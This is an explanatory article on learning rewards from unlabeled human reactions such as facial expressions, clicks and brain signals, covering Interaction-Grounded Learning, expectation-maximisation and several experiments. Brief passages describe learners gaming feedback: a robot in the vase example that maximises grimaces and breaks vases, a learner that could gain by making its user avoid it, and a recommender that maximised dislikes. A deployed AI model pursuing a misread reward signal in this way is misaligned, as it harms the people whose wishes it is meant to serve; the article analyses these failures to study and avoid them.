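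The method tries to guess the last action from the feedback. Suppose the robot puts an object in one of ten places at random, then has to guess which place from only the object and the owner's reaction. Before seeing the reaction, it gives each place a probability of 10%. A reaction that means "right" leaves only one possible place, while one that means "wrong" rules out that place and leaves the other nine at about 11% each. The method therefore treats a reaction as approval if it narrows the guess a lot, whether this owner shows approval with a smile or a grunt.

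In a simulated task, Zhang and colleagues reversed the feedback in about 30% of the episodes, and the context showed which ones. After 40,000 episodes, their learner's average reward was about 0.70, close to the best possible 0.729. Their second test used roughly 3,700 dialogues about booking restaurants and films, with wrong answers written by a language model. The learner's average reward rose to 0.95 out of a possible 1.

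The theorem behind the method limits the learner's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. This limit grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T episodes, so the limit on the average loss per episode shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). Cutting that limit to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many episodes. For single-step tasks, earlier work gives a regret limit that grows as T^(2/3), so the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as many.

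Zhang and colleagues still assume that the right decoder identifies the reward perfectly and that good actions are fairly rare. They also need the designer to label dead ends with a reward. For example, a robot that has jammed every drawer gets the same reaction whatever it does next, so it can't tell from the reactions whether its situation is good or bad.

### The vase

In many homes, good actions are common and bad ones are rare. Suppose a robot can make ten movements in a room. Nine are harmless, but the owner grimaces after them 20% of the time for other reasons. The tenth breaks a vase, and the owner grimaces after it 80% of the time.

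Assume the owner's face depends only on whether something broke, so the original independence assumption holds. Count a harmless movement as a reward of 1 and a broken vase as 0. Random movement then earns 0.9 on average, and the search from *Interaction-Grounded Learning* compares these two pairs:

| What the robot takes a grimace to mean | Policy it would learn | Difference from random movement | Decoder's gap | Score |
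|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | Never break a vase | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Approval | Always break a vase | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.54 |

The robot treats grimaces as approval and breaks vases whenever it can, because the search selects the kind of reaction that the robot can increase the most. When the robot moves at random, the owner grimaces 26% of the time. By breaking vases, the robot can raise this to 80%, which gives grimaces a score of 0.54. It can raise straight faces only from 74% to 80%. More data will reinforce this error, because the score of 0.54 is not a statistical fluke.

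This doesn't refute the theorem, because its condition, which would require 0.06 to exceed 0.9, is false here. But the robot can't tell this from the owner's face. It would see the same reactions from an owner who dislikes nine of the movements, wants the vase broken and grimaces when pleased.

Guessing the action from the reaction leads to the same mistake. A grimace raises the probability that the robot broke the vase from 10% to 31%, while a straight face leaves the probability of each harmless movement at about 11%. Because the grimace narrows down the possible actions more, a robot that expects good actions to be rare would mistake it for the positive reaction.

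Xie and colleagues' version could avoid the mistake if the designer told the robot that each movement is usually harmless, which is possible because their baseline may be clearly good instead of clearly bad. The vase would also have to stand in different places on different days so that the same movement sometimes turned out well and sometimes badly, because their method needs to compare the two kinds of occasion.

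In each case, someone has to know whether good actions are rare or common in the task, which is often easy to find out without knowing anything about faces. A designer who has no idea how a particular owner will react still knows that a book put in a random place is probably in the wrong place, and that a random movement in a tidy room probably does no harm. The robot could first learn what a grimace means by putting books away, then rely on that meaning when it moves around the vase, as long as grimaces mean the same thing in both tasks.

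### Signals that sort consistently

Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer use the structure of the tasks instead of assuming how often actions are good. In their 25-square grid, the machine keeps the task under which the user's signals sort most consistently.

The list of tasks usually rules out the reversed reading. A user who wants the machine to reach the middle square approves of moves towards it. A user who wanted the opposite would approve of every move away from it, but "get away from the middle square" is not on the list. No other task on the list calls for the same moves, so every wrong task will eventually sort the signals badly.

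Grizou and colleagues first tried the idea with speech. *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, Jonathan Grizou's thesis, describes a robot that picks up and places objects on a person's spoken instructions, without being given the meanings of the sounds in advance. According to his website, the robot had to identify the arrangement of cubes the user had in mind. The thesis concludes that a machine can learn a new task and the meaning of noisy, unlabelled signals at the same time. In the scenarios it considers, the signals meant either "correct" and "incorrect" or directions such as "go left".

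A robot doesn't need this comparison of tasks if it has another signal whose meaning is already known. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), the robot isn't told what a pointing gesture means, but it has a reward function or feedback that it can already interpret, and it uses this to learn what the gestures mean.

The brain-signal experiments tested the method with people in real time. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou et al., 2014), four users guided an agent to a target in a virtual world without prior calibration. *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) followed with eight users. Each user watched a cursor on a grid of the same size and judged every move while electrodes recorded the brain's response. Users could see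 the goal, which was hidden from the machine. Each session had 500 moves and took about 50 minutes.

Users had working control from the start. Iturrate and colleagues report that users reached their first goal sooner than with standard calibration, and reached more goals in the same time. Some of this advantage comes from not having to calibrate first. The signals seemed about as good as those from standard calibration, though the direct comparison with earlier sessions covered only three people.

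Iturrate and colleagues also changed the machine's calculation to give unusual signals more probability, because an earlier version had become overconfident and failed. With this change, a single misjudgement by the user has less influence. Signals from an owner's face would need this protection even more, because the participants, unlike an owner, kept their eyes still, blinked only during breaks, and knew they were supposed to judge every move.

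The method fails when the list of possible tasks includes both a task and its reverse. For example, moves down or left are correct if the user wants the cursor to reach the bottom left corner, but wrong if they want it to reach the top right corner. Both tasks fit the user's signals equally well, because a signal that means "correct" under one task would mean "wrong" under the other.

In the experiment, the cursor had a fifth action, announcing that it had reached the goal. On any square between the two corners, this announcement is wrong whichever corner the user wants. The user's next signal is therefore an example of "incorrect", which the machine can use to interpret the other signals.

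A household robot choosing between two shelves could do something similar by putting the cup on the floor. If the owner wants the cup on one of the shelves, the floor is wrong whichever shelf that is, so the robot can see how this owner reacts to a mistake.

Iturrate and colleagues also used prior knowledge of the signals. Brain responses to errors have more power on average than responses to correct moves, so if two tasks fit equally well, the machine favours the one under which the "incorrect" signals are stronger. This directly rules out the reversed reaction model. Such knowledge is also a weak label, but it applies to people in general and requires no calibration for each user. The grimaces at the coffee-making robot suggest a similar rule for faces, since people grimaced at some of its errors and never at anything else.

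An explanation that fits the reactions can still be wrong if something else in the room changes along with the robot's actions. For example, if the owner smiles at a comedy playing next to the left shelf when the robot puts the cup there, those smiles would fit the hypothesis that the owner wants the cup on that shelf.

### Infants

Most children learn to read their parents' faces without being given a list of what expressions mean. This seems to prove that a learner needs neither labels nor special assumptions. If an infant can work out what a smile means by watching how people respond, a robot with enough data should be able to do the same.

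The reversal ambiguity applies to infants as much as to robots. An infant with no inborn bias could never rule out that people smile at what they hate, which counts against the argument's assumption that infants start without one. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion about humans in general. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Neither observation nor a preference for simple explanations can produce this agreement, so people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

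Infants also have something close to labels. When a parent smiles while feeding a hungry baby, the baby sees the smile as it feels relief, much as Cui and colleagues' training data paired faces with the taxi's earnings. This could teach the baby that smiles accompany things that are good for the baby. To conclude that the parent is pleased too, the baby has to assume that other people's faces relate to their feelings as its own face relates to its own feelings. A robot has neither hunger nor a face that moves when it is satisfied, so its designer would have to supply both the pairing and the assumption.

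The mathematics shows that some part must be inborn, but that part could be quite small. The reversal leaves only one yes-or-no question open, and a slight inborn preference for smiles over scowls might be enough to settle it. An infant would also have to reject absurd explanations, such as the one in which the parent wants nothing and smiles out of habit, and that may take more than this preference. Only experiments with infants can show how much they start with.

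## Finding hidden categories of reaction

People smile for different reasons, so a robot that has learned what its owner's smiles usually mean can still misread many of them. The owner smiles with delight when the robot finishes the bookshelf, and smiles to console it when it drops a book. If nobody has labelled the smiles, delight and consolation are latent categories that the robot has to infer from its own records.

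Reactions can belong to one category because they look alike, because they have the same cause, or because they have the same bearing on utility, meaning that they support the same conclusion about how good the robot's action was. These groupings can differ, as five reactions from one invented evening show:

| What the owner does | Appearance | Cause | Bearing on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles when the robot shelves the last book | Broad smile | Pleasure at the robot's work | The action was good |
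| Smiles at a joke on the phone | Broad smile | The joke | None |
| Nods when the robot hangs up a coat | Nod | Pleasure at the robot's work | The action was good |
| Smiles when the robot drops a book | Smile with raised inner brows | A wish to console the robot | The action was bad |
| Sighs when the robot knocks over a lamp | Sigh | Annoyance | The action was bad |

A robot that sorted reactions by appearance would group the smile at the shelf with the smile at the joke. Sorting by cause would separate those two smiles, but it would also separate the consoling smile from the sigh, even though both follow something going wrong.

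Reactions with the same cause can also correspond to different levels of utility. An owner who smiles at progress will smile when the robot goes from breaking three cups to breaking one, and again when it goes from breaking one to breaking none, even though it still broke a cup the first time.

The robot needs to know how reactions relate to utility, but its camera records only what they look like. Inferring their causes can help the robot link their appearance to utility.

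### Sorting faces by appearance

Software that recognises facial movements usually learns them from labels. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, relies on 1,766,225 video frames and images labelled with the muscle movements they show. In *Discrete Facial Encoding*, Tran, Siniukov and colleagues (2025) used a program to derive a vocabulary of facial movements without such labels.

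The method begins with existing software that fits a three-dimensional model to a photograph. The software separates the expression from the shape of the face and the position of the head, and describes the expression with 50 numbers. A neural network compresses these numbers and matches the result to the nearest of 64 templates. It subtracts that template, matches the remainder to another, and repeats this until it has used four. Training adjusts the network and the templates so that the four templates together reproduce the original expression as closely as possible. One template might capture most of a smile, and another might add a slight lift on one side.

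Tran and colleagues trained the system on about 350,000 images without expression labels, then searched about 300,000 video frames for faces with identical codes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these matching faces had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.55 for faces that human coders had given the same action units. Some of this advantage may arise because the system's codes divide faces into smaller groups, which tend to contain more similar faces.

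They also tested the templates on 45 videos in which 15 actors posed smiles of reward, affiliation or dominance. Affiliation smiles signal friendliness, and dominance smiles signal superiority. On all three performance measures, a classifier that used the templates did better than one that used action units, but its best score was only about 71 out of 100. The classifier also needed labelled smiles to learn which templates went with which type, so the templates alone did not reveal what the smiles were for.

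This system analyses still images of faces and ignores gaze, head position and body movement, so it would miss much of what a household robot's owner does, such as nodding. Cederborg and Oudeyer cite 2009 work by Mohammad, Nishida and Okada in which a robot learned gestures, actions and the associations between them without supervision. However, those gestures were instructions to the robot, unlike an owner's flinch.

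### Sorting reactions by cause

Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest modelling a person as a collection of generators, each a way of producing reactions. One generator might produce encouragement when a robot has failed a lot and looks sad. Another might produce a surprised and angry face when the robot breaks something. If a robot throws a basketball through a window, this reaction can help it work out that the problem was the window, not the ball's distance from the hoop. A third might make the person look at whichever object the robot has just handled badly.

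Each generator has a rule for what reaction it produces and a tendency to become active in particular situations. These tendencies determine how likely each generator is to be active, before the robot takes the reaction into account. If the tendency to console is 3 and the tendency to show delight is 7, and nothing else makes this owner smile, 30% of smiles are consoling and 70% are delighted.

The robot can improve on these percentages by looking for other cues. Suppose that the owner raises their inner brows during 60% of consoling smiles and 10% of delighted ones. When the robot sees a smile with raised brows, it multiplies each category's share by the probability of the cue:

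consoling: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

delighted: 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

The probability that the smile is consoling is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 72%. For a smile without raised brows, it is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 16%.

The robot should not count the smile with raised brows as praise. If this owner consoles only after failures and shows delight only after successes, there is a 72% chance that the action failed. Counting the smile as praise would make the robot more likely to repeat what was probably a mistake.

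Out of 100 smiles, 30 are consoling, so a robot that counted them all as praise would be wrong 30 times. If it ignored the 25 smiles with raised brows, it would be wrong about 12 of the remaining 75. If it instead treated raised brows as a sign of failure, it could use all 100 smiles and would be wrong 19 times. Keeping the probabilities would be better still, because a smile with raised brows, which has a 72% chance of meaning failure, should affect the robot's estimate of utility less than a certain failure.

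A consoling smile can still mean that the robot should keep trying, as the mother's encouragement did for the toddler with the box.

The probability that a smile is consoling also depends on the situation. After a long run of failures, the owner might console more often, so that 60% of smiles are consoling. A smile with raised brows would then be consoling with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 90%.

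### Two bell curves

In the brow example, the robot already knew how common each category was and how often the brows went up in each. A robot in a new home has to learn these numbers from unsorted smiles. To sort them into consoling and delighted, it needs to know how the two kinds differ, but to measure that difference it needs smiles that are already sorted. Expectation–maximisation starts with a guess, then alternates between sorting the smiles and measuring how the two kinds differ.

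Suppose the robot measures how long smiles last, and has seen four that lasted 1, 2, 4 and 5 seconds. It assumes there are two equally common categories, short smiles and long smiles. In each category, the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one second, but the robot doesn't know where the curves are centred. It guesses 2 seconds for short smiles and 3 seconds for long ones.

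The height of a curve with centre m at a length of x seconds is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2). For the 4-second smile, this is 0.135 on the short curve and 0.607 on the long one. The robot therefore gives this smile a probability of 0.607 / (0.135 + 0.607) = 82% of being long. It does the same for the others:

| Length of smile | Probability of "short" | Probability of "long" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 82% | 18% |
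| 2 seconds | 62% | 38% |
| 4 seconds | 18% | 82% |
| 5 seconds | 8% | 92% |

The robot then moves each curve to the average length of its smiles, weighting each smile by its probability of belonging there. For the long curve, this is

(0.18 × 1 + 0.38 × 2 + 0.82 × 4 + 0.92 × 5) / (0.18 + 0.38 + 0.82 + 0.92) ≈ 3.8 seconds

The short curve moves to about 1.9 seconds. With the curves further apart, the robot can sort the smiles more confidently, which moves the curves again. After another round they are at about 1.6 and 4.3 seconds, and they eventually settle at about 1.6 and 4.4.

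The robot has now found two groups of smiles, but it hasn't learned whether the long ones show delight. It also hasn't used any information about what it was doing when the owner smiled.

### Adding utility

Cederborg and Oudeyer's multiple-generator algorithm applies the same method to a person's reactions and wishes together. The robot starts with rough estimates of what the owner wants, what reactions each generator produces and when each generator is active. It then repeats four steps:

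1. **Guess which generator produced each reaction.** The robot uses its current estimates to give each smile a probability of being consoling, as it did with the raised brows.
2. **Update the estimate of utility.** A smile that is probably delighted raises the estimated utility of the action before it. A smile that is probably consoling doesn't, and may lower it.
3. **Update what each generator produces.** With a new estimate of what the owner wants, the robot re-examines the reactions it has assigned to each generator. It may find that consoling smiles come with raised brows more often than it thought.
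4. **Update when each generator is active.** The robot might find that most consoling smiles come after several failures in a row, which helps it sort the smiles in the next round.

Each step can improve the results of the other steps because a better estimate of utility can change the apparent cause of a reaction. In one of Cederborg and Oudeyer's examples, a learner hears "good robot" after its basketball lands close to the hoop. If the learner later works out that the teacher cares only whether the ball goes in, it can reinterpret the comment as praise for getting closer than before.

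Cederborg and Oudeyer did not test the algorithm. They expect its success to depend on the same things as other uses of expectation–maximisation, such as how many quantities the learner has to estimate and how much good data it has.

### Poor solutions and too many categories

Repeating the steps does not always lead to the right categories. If both bell curves start at 3 seconds, each smile has a 50% chance of belonging to either curve, so both curves stay at 3 seconds however often the robot repeats the steps. Moving one curve slightly would fix this example, but with many generators the robot can get stuck at a solution that small changes don't improve.

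The robot can run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the solution that best predicts the reactions. It still needs an anchor to choose between the plain and reversed readings of a smile.

Some records also contain too little information to reveal any categories. If the robot records only whether the owner's brows go up during a smile, it will see raised brows in 25% of smiles. The categories in the brow example explain this, but so would a single category in which the brows go up 25% of the time. To describe two categories, the robot has to estimate three numbers (one category's share of the smiles and the rate of raised brows in each category), but its record contains only the overall rate of raised brows.

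More cues help if they tend to occur together. Suppose the robot also records whether the owner tilts their head and whether they speak softly. It now has seven unknown numbers to estimate, and the frequencies of the different combinations of cues give it seven independent measurements. This is usually enough to recover the two categories if the cues vary independently within each one. Raised brows and a tilted head may not be independent, since both could depend on how sorry the owner feels for the robot. The robot could then mistake strong and weak consolation for two different categories.

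The robot also has to choose how many categories to allow. Extra categories let it fit old records more closely. With four recorded smiles, for example, it could give each its own bell curve. Tran and colleagues fixed the number of templates before training. Cederborg and Oudeyer's learner can instead discard generators that predict new reactions badly. A robot could also check whether a distinction would change its behaviour. If the owner has two delighted smiles that follow good actions equally often, the robot loses little by treating them as one.

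### Categories without names

Expectation–maximisation finds groups but doesn't name them. In the bell-curve example, swapping the names "short" and "long" would leave the fit unchanged. Researchers can supply names in advance, as *LaScA* (2026) does with a list of descriptions for facial movements, such as "sad vulnerability" for raised inner brows and "shame reflection" for a downward look. These descriptions would mislead a robot whose owner raises their inner brows to console it or looks down to read.

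A robot can use a category without a name for it. Cederborg and Oudeyer imagine a detector for moments when a teacher looks at the robot and an object, and checks that the robot is looking at the object too. Suppose the robot notices that demonstrations at these moments are unusually reliable. The teacher may be trying harder, or the camera may have a better view of the teacher's face. The robot can give these demonstrations more weight without knowing which explanation is right.

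Knowing why the demonstrations were reliable matters more when the situation changes. Moving the camera could make them less reliable if the reason was the camera's good view, but it wouldn't if the reason was that the teacher was trying harder.

### Users who react in opposite ways

Even a well-chosen set of categories may not apply to the next person. One owner's raised brows may show consolation, while another raises them during every smile. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for recommender systems, which choose what to show people, such as news articles and pictures. It uses clicks, likes and similar acts as signals instead of facial expressions. Like smiles, clicks are ambiguous, since people sometimes click on articles they dislike.

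Their version of Interaction-Grounded Learning allows different users to express themselves differently, but assumes that how each user expresses satisfaction, dissatisfaction or indifference doesn't depend on what the system shows them.

In the two-state version, a user is either satisfied or not. Like Zhang and colleagues' learner, this one treats feedback as approval if it makes the last action much easier to guess. This works if users like few items. But when Maghakian and colleagues used the learner on data from a real product, it sometimes maximised feedback that was obviously negative. Users ignored most items, so strong dislike was as rare as strong liking, and the learner could not distinguish the two.

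They therefore used three reward states: 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. To find the reactions that aren't indifferent, they assume that users would be indifferent to more than half of what a baseline policy, such as random choice, shows them. Let p(a) be the probability that this policy shows item a. If the feedback reveals that the user was indifferent, the probability that the item was a becomes

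p(a) × P(indifferent | a) / P(indifferent)

The probability in the numerator is at most 1 and the one in the denominator is more than ½, so the result is less than 2p(a). If feedback reveals the reward state perfectly, any feedback that more than doubles an item's probability must therefore come from a satisfied or dissatisfied user.

For example, suppose a system shows one of ten pictures at random to someone who loves one, hates one and ignores the other eight. Before the person reacts, each picture has a 10% probability of being the one shown. If the person ignores the picture, the probability rises to 12.5% for each of those eight, which is below the 20% threshold. The person's reaction to the loved picture raises that picture's probability to 100%, but their reaction to the hated picture does the same for the hated one.

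To tell satisfaction from dissatisfaction, the learner needs a signal that never follows satisfaction but sometimes follows dissatisfaction. A "dislike" button might provide one. The designer also has to estimate how often dissatisfied users give this signal. The method therefore needs a weak label, but not for every signal.

The household robot has a similar problem with the vase. The method would mark the owner's grimace as extreme but wouldn't show whether it was good or bad. If the owner sometimes also shouted "No!", and never did so when satisfied, the shout could serve as the definitely negative signal. The robot could then learn that breaking the vase was bad even if the owner usually only grimaced. However, the method's guarantee wouldn't apply, because the owner also grimaces after harmless movements.

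### Tests with simulated and real users

Maghakian and colleagues first tested whether the two-state version could find groups of users with opposite habits. They simulated 100 users and 100 feedback words. Half of the users responded to success with "good" words and to failure with "bad" words, and the other half did the reverse. The learner knew which user was responding, but not what any word meant or which users reversed the meanings. It correctly sorted the users into two groups and the words into two groups.

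*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, an earlier workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, simulated users who could like, dislike, click, skip or do nothing. When users could be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied, the two-state learner swung back and forth between pleasing and displeasing them. The three-state learner quickly learned to please them, even though dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time and otherwise skipped the item. Making dislikes rarer slowed its learning but did not prevent it.

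In this simulation, each signal occurred in exactly one reward state, so a skip always meant dissatisfaction. Smiles are much less consistent. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that their production data doesn't meet this condition either, because users sometimes give signals by accident.

The researchers also simulated readers of five news outlets, using data from 2016 Facebook posts. The three-state learner treated the "angry" reaction as definitely negative and performed about equally well for all five groups. A policy that maximised comments increased dissatisfaction in three of the groups. The researchers estimated the readers' rewards from the overall reactions to each post, so the test doesn't show whether individual readers were satisfied.

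The production test used millions of interactions from an image recommendation system with hundreds of millions of users. Compared with the existing system, whose reward function engineers had designed by hand, the learners' results were as follows (the ranges are 95% confidence intervals):

| Learner | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | +0.5% (−7% to +9%) | −5% (−9% to −1%) | +34% (+14% to +56%) |
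| Three-state | +7% (0% to +15%) | +3% (−2% to +5%) | +7% (−25% to +27%) |

The two-state learner clearly did harm, which supports having a third state. The three-state learner was not clearly better or worse than the existing system. Maghakian and colleagues say in their discussion that it outperformed the hand-designed reward, but the intervals support only their more cautious claim that the two are equivalent. Matching a carefully tuned system without using its reward function is still useful.

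In a separate comparison, a policy that maximised clicks received about 40% more dislikes than the three-state learner, and slightly fewer clicks.

Clicks are easier to handle than faces because the product's users could give only four kinds of feedback, and the system recorded each one without error. A household robot would first have to decide where one facial reaction ends and the next begins.

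### Testing a category by acting

A recommender system can learn from millions of interactions, but a household robot may see only a few reactions a day. The robot can learn more from them by choosing actions for which its hypotheses predict different reactions.

Suppose the robot loads the dishwasher well for the first time and the owner smiles. The smile may be praise for the quality of the work or for the progress since the last attempt. To find out which, Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest repeating the action, as with the owner who rated actions with numbers. An owner who praises quality should smile after 80% of good loads, while one who praises progress should smile after 80% of improvements and 20% of other loads.

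The robot loads the dishwasher equally well three more times, and the owner keeps a straight face each time. The probability of three straight faces is 0.2³ = 0.8% if the owner praises quality and 0.8³ = 51.2% if they praise progress. Starting from even odds, the robot should be about 98% sure that the smile was for progress.

Boredom would also explain the straight faces, so this conclusion is too strong, and more repetition won't rule boredom out. A better test is an attempt that improves on the last one but is still bad, such as cracking one plate after cracking two. An owner who praises progress may smile at this, but one who was bored by a series of good loads has no obvious reason to. The robot shouldn't crack plates on purpose, but it can search its records for such accidents.

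Cederborg and Oudeyer also suggest that a learner point out mistakes it suspects it has made. A robot that suspects it has scratched a table can point to the scratch and watch its owner's face. An owner who had been smiling at the clean table may frown, which would show that the smile depended on not having seen the scratch. If the owner instead smiles with raised brows, the robot may have found an example of a consoling smile.

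A robot with an expressive face could test for consolation more directly. When it fails at a task it already understands, it could sometimes look sad and sometimes look neutral. Smiles that appear mainly when it looks sad are probably consoling, and the robot can check which of the owner's facial movements accompany them.

The active version of the algorithm combines such tests with the four steps. The robot picks an action that should help it choose between its hypotheses, watches the person's reaction, and discards generators that predicted it badly. It then updates its estimates and repeats the process for as long as the person keeps giving feedback.

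## Systems that have learned from faces and gestures

Several research groups have built systems that learn from people's faces and head movements, and all of these systems used labels of some kind. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2023, so they are better evidence about which labels are useful than about what current technology can do.

### A detector and a fixed rule

The simplest systems apply a designer's rule to the output of an expression detector. Cederborg describes a robot called Leo that estimates how a person feels about an object they are both attending to. Leo tends to explore the object if the person seems pleased, avoid it if they seem afraid and reject it if they seem disgusted. Li and colleagues describe a robot tutor that worked with 34 preschool children over two months. Its reward was a sum of how positive and how engaged each child looked, with weights its designers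 had fixed in advance. The robot could adapt how it motivated each child, but a child who looked engaged would earn it the same reward whether or not they learned anything.

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) wanted to use people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. They first ran a pilot study in which seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. The ratings had correlations of 0.58 with contentment, 0.55 with amusement, −0.58 with concentration and −0.41 with sadness. The researchers therefore counted contentment and amusement as good, and concentration and sadness as bad.

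They then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches. Sketch RNN can represent each sketch as a list of 128 numbers. One network learned to predict viewers' expressions from these numbers, and another learned to adjust the numbers so that the predicted expressions became more positive. The data included fewer than 70 sketches of each kind of object.

The researchers showed people drawings from the original and adjusted models in random order, without revealing which was which. In a test with 76 people, the adjusted model's drawings produced significantly more amusement and less sadness. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended directions, but not significantly. This test is a little circular, because it uses expressions to score a model that had been trained to improve them. A second test asked 79 people which of two drawings they preferred. They chose the adjusted model's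 drawing about 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). The statistical test overstates how certain this result is, because it treats every choice as independent even though each person made dozens of them.

Facial expressions were a noisy measure of how much people liked the sketches. Jaques and colleagues noticed that people smiled at the idea of a machine making drawings, and at their own faces on the webcam. One person smiled broadly at a scribble. People also looked sadder and seemed to concentrate less as they saw more sketches. A system that treated concentration as disapproval would therefore score later sketches higher, while one that relied on sadness would score them lower.

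The experiment was easier than learning in a home because each person was looking at one drawing and the system knew which. It shows only that the system learned what viewers like on average, which may not be what a particular owner likes. Jaques and colleagues compared the adjusted model only with the original. Training another model on the same reactions, shuffled among the drawings, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the faces.

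### Button presses as labels

The learner in *Face valuing* controls a simulated hand that must choose the right grip for an object and then move forward to grasp it. The user has one button, which gives the learner a reward of −5 and sends the hand back to the start. All other rewards are 0. The learner bases its decisions on 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and gets no information about which object is in front of it or which grip it has chosen.

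For each combination of expression and action, the learner estimates the total reward that will follow. If the user often presses the button after the hand moves forward despite a sad face, the estimate for that combination becomes negative. The estimate for moving forward when the user looks pleased stays close to 0. The learner therefore learned to wait at the start and switch between grips until the user gave a "go ahead" expression.

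In the hardest test, the hand was given a new object in each of 15 rounds. The user pressed the button an average of 137 times with this learner, 78% fewer than the 624 with a learner that had no facial input. When there were only two grips to choose from, the learner without facial input did better.

The comparison in the hardest test favoured the learner that could see the face, because the other learner was given only an identity number for each object and could not apply what it had learned about one object to the next. The right grip was as wide as the object, so a learner that could measure widths might have needed far fewer button presses.

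All the results came from one well-trained user, who was told to make simple, repeatable expressions. The user didn't know which learner was being tested, which is a strength of the experiment. But the learner only learned what the user's face meant, not which grip suited which object, so it would have no basis for choosing if the user looked away. A household robot built this way would need its owner to react to one shelf after another for every book, until the owner approved of one.

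Cederborg, discussing what appears to be the same experiment, points out that a learner that gets feedback only from a negative button can't gain by learning slowly or by causing problems and fixing them. It could still gain by making the user avoid it.

Li and colleagues studied a far less controlled group, visitors aged 6 to 72 at a science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors pressed keys to give a video-game character positive or negative feedback. The researchers told some of them that their facial expressions would also train the character, although only the key presses did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard with the scores of friends and relatives playing in the same room.

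The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether a key press was positive or negative. They tested it on people whose videos it had not seen in training:

| Condition | Positive feedback recognised | Negative feedback recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses only | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told that expressions count | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
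| Both | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing was right about half the time. In the first condition, the network detected "positive" in 62% of the positive clips and 31% of the negative ones, so its likelihood ratio was 2. With both changes, the ratio rose to about 3.2. People probably exaggerated when they thought their expressions would train the character. The owner of a household robot has no reason to do this, so the first condition is probably the best guide to what a robot would see at home.

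To test whether the character could learn from faces alone, the researchers replayed the recorded training sessions with the network's prediction in place of each key press. In three of the conditions, the character did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the condition with both changes, it scored about 10, compared with about 20 when it learned from the correct positive or negative signals.

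Even this test gave the character some help, because the key presses showed when to look at the visitor's face. The visitors also never saw a character that was learning from their expressions, so they could not react to the mistakes it would have made. Li and colleagues did not think the network was ready for a live test, partly because people smile for reasons unrelated to the character.

### Preferences that people report

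Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, asked people directly which of two behaviours they preferred. Their 194 participants played two online games of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. In one game, the partner came over to help while it still had its own enemies left. In the other, it shot its own enemies before helping. The researchers did not ask anyone to be expressive. Afterwards, 60% said they preferred the late help, 26% preferred the early help and 14% had no preference.

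The researchers trained four kinds of model to predict these answers and tested each model on a person who was not in its training data. They measured performance with the F1 score, averaged over the three possible answers. The F1 score for an answer is high only if a model predicts that answer for most of the people who gave it and rarely for others. A model that always predicted "late" would have an average score of 0.25.

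Models that used only questionnaires about the two games scored between 0.50 and 0.52. When the researchers added data on gaze, head position and facial movements, three models' scores rose to between 0.54 and 0.56, while the fourth's fell from 0.50 to 0.47. Adding information about the game raised the best score to 0.60.

This is weak evidence that faces help. Candon and colleagues tried many ways of processing the data and reported the best score for each type of input. There were many more ways to process the non-verbal data than the questionnaires, so models that used both were more likely to get a higher best score by chance. None of the models used non-verbal data alone, so the study doesn't show how well faces predict preferences without a questionnaire. The questionnaires also asked whether players liked the partner's behaviour, which is close to what the models were trying to predict.

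In one model, the most useful facial data included blinks, raised outer brows, stretched lips and lowered corners of the mouth. A designer who wrote a rule for smiles and frowns would probably have left out blinking.

### A known reward

Cui and colleagues wanted a machine to learn from people who weren't trying to teach it. They had 17 people, mostly computer science students, watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid of 64 squares. The taxi's score rose by 6 for picking up a passenger and fell by 1 for hitting a roadblock and by 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers made it drive badly by having it choose at random which kind of object to head for. Participants started with $12 in poker chips and gained or lost chips with the taxi's score. The researchers said they were recording participants' reactions for research, but didn't say that a machine would learn from them.

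The method has two stages. In the first, a neural network learns to predict the taxi's latest reward from the person's face and head movements, without any information about the taxi or the objects around it. In the second, a learner uses the trained network in a task whose rewards it doesn't know.

Six of the researchers first tried to do the network's job themselves. They watched videos of participants' faces next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. The researchers scored each ranking with Kendall's τ:

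τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / total number of pairs

A perfect ranking of three objects scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. The six people averaged 0.21, so they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. Only the best scorer, at 0.57, clearly did better than chance after the researchers corrected for testing six people. One person scored −0.18, below the average for random rankings.

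Two of the researchers also marked the gestures in the videos. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, usually after about a second and a half. Smiles were common but had no strong link to either. Reactions to hitting roadblocks and parked cars looked much the same, although the penalty for hitting a parked car was five times as large.

The trained network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on new videos of the people it had trained on. The best version also learned to predict gestures the researchers had marked, so it relied on human labels as well as the known rewards. A version without those labels did better than chance too, but the evidence for this was weaker.

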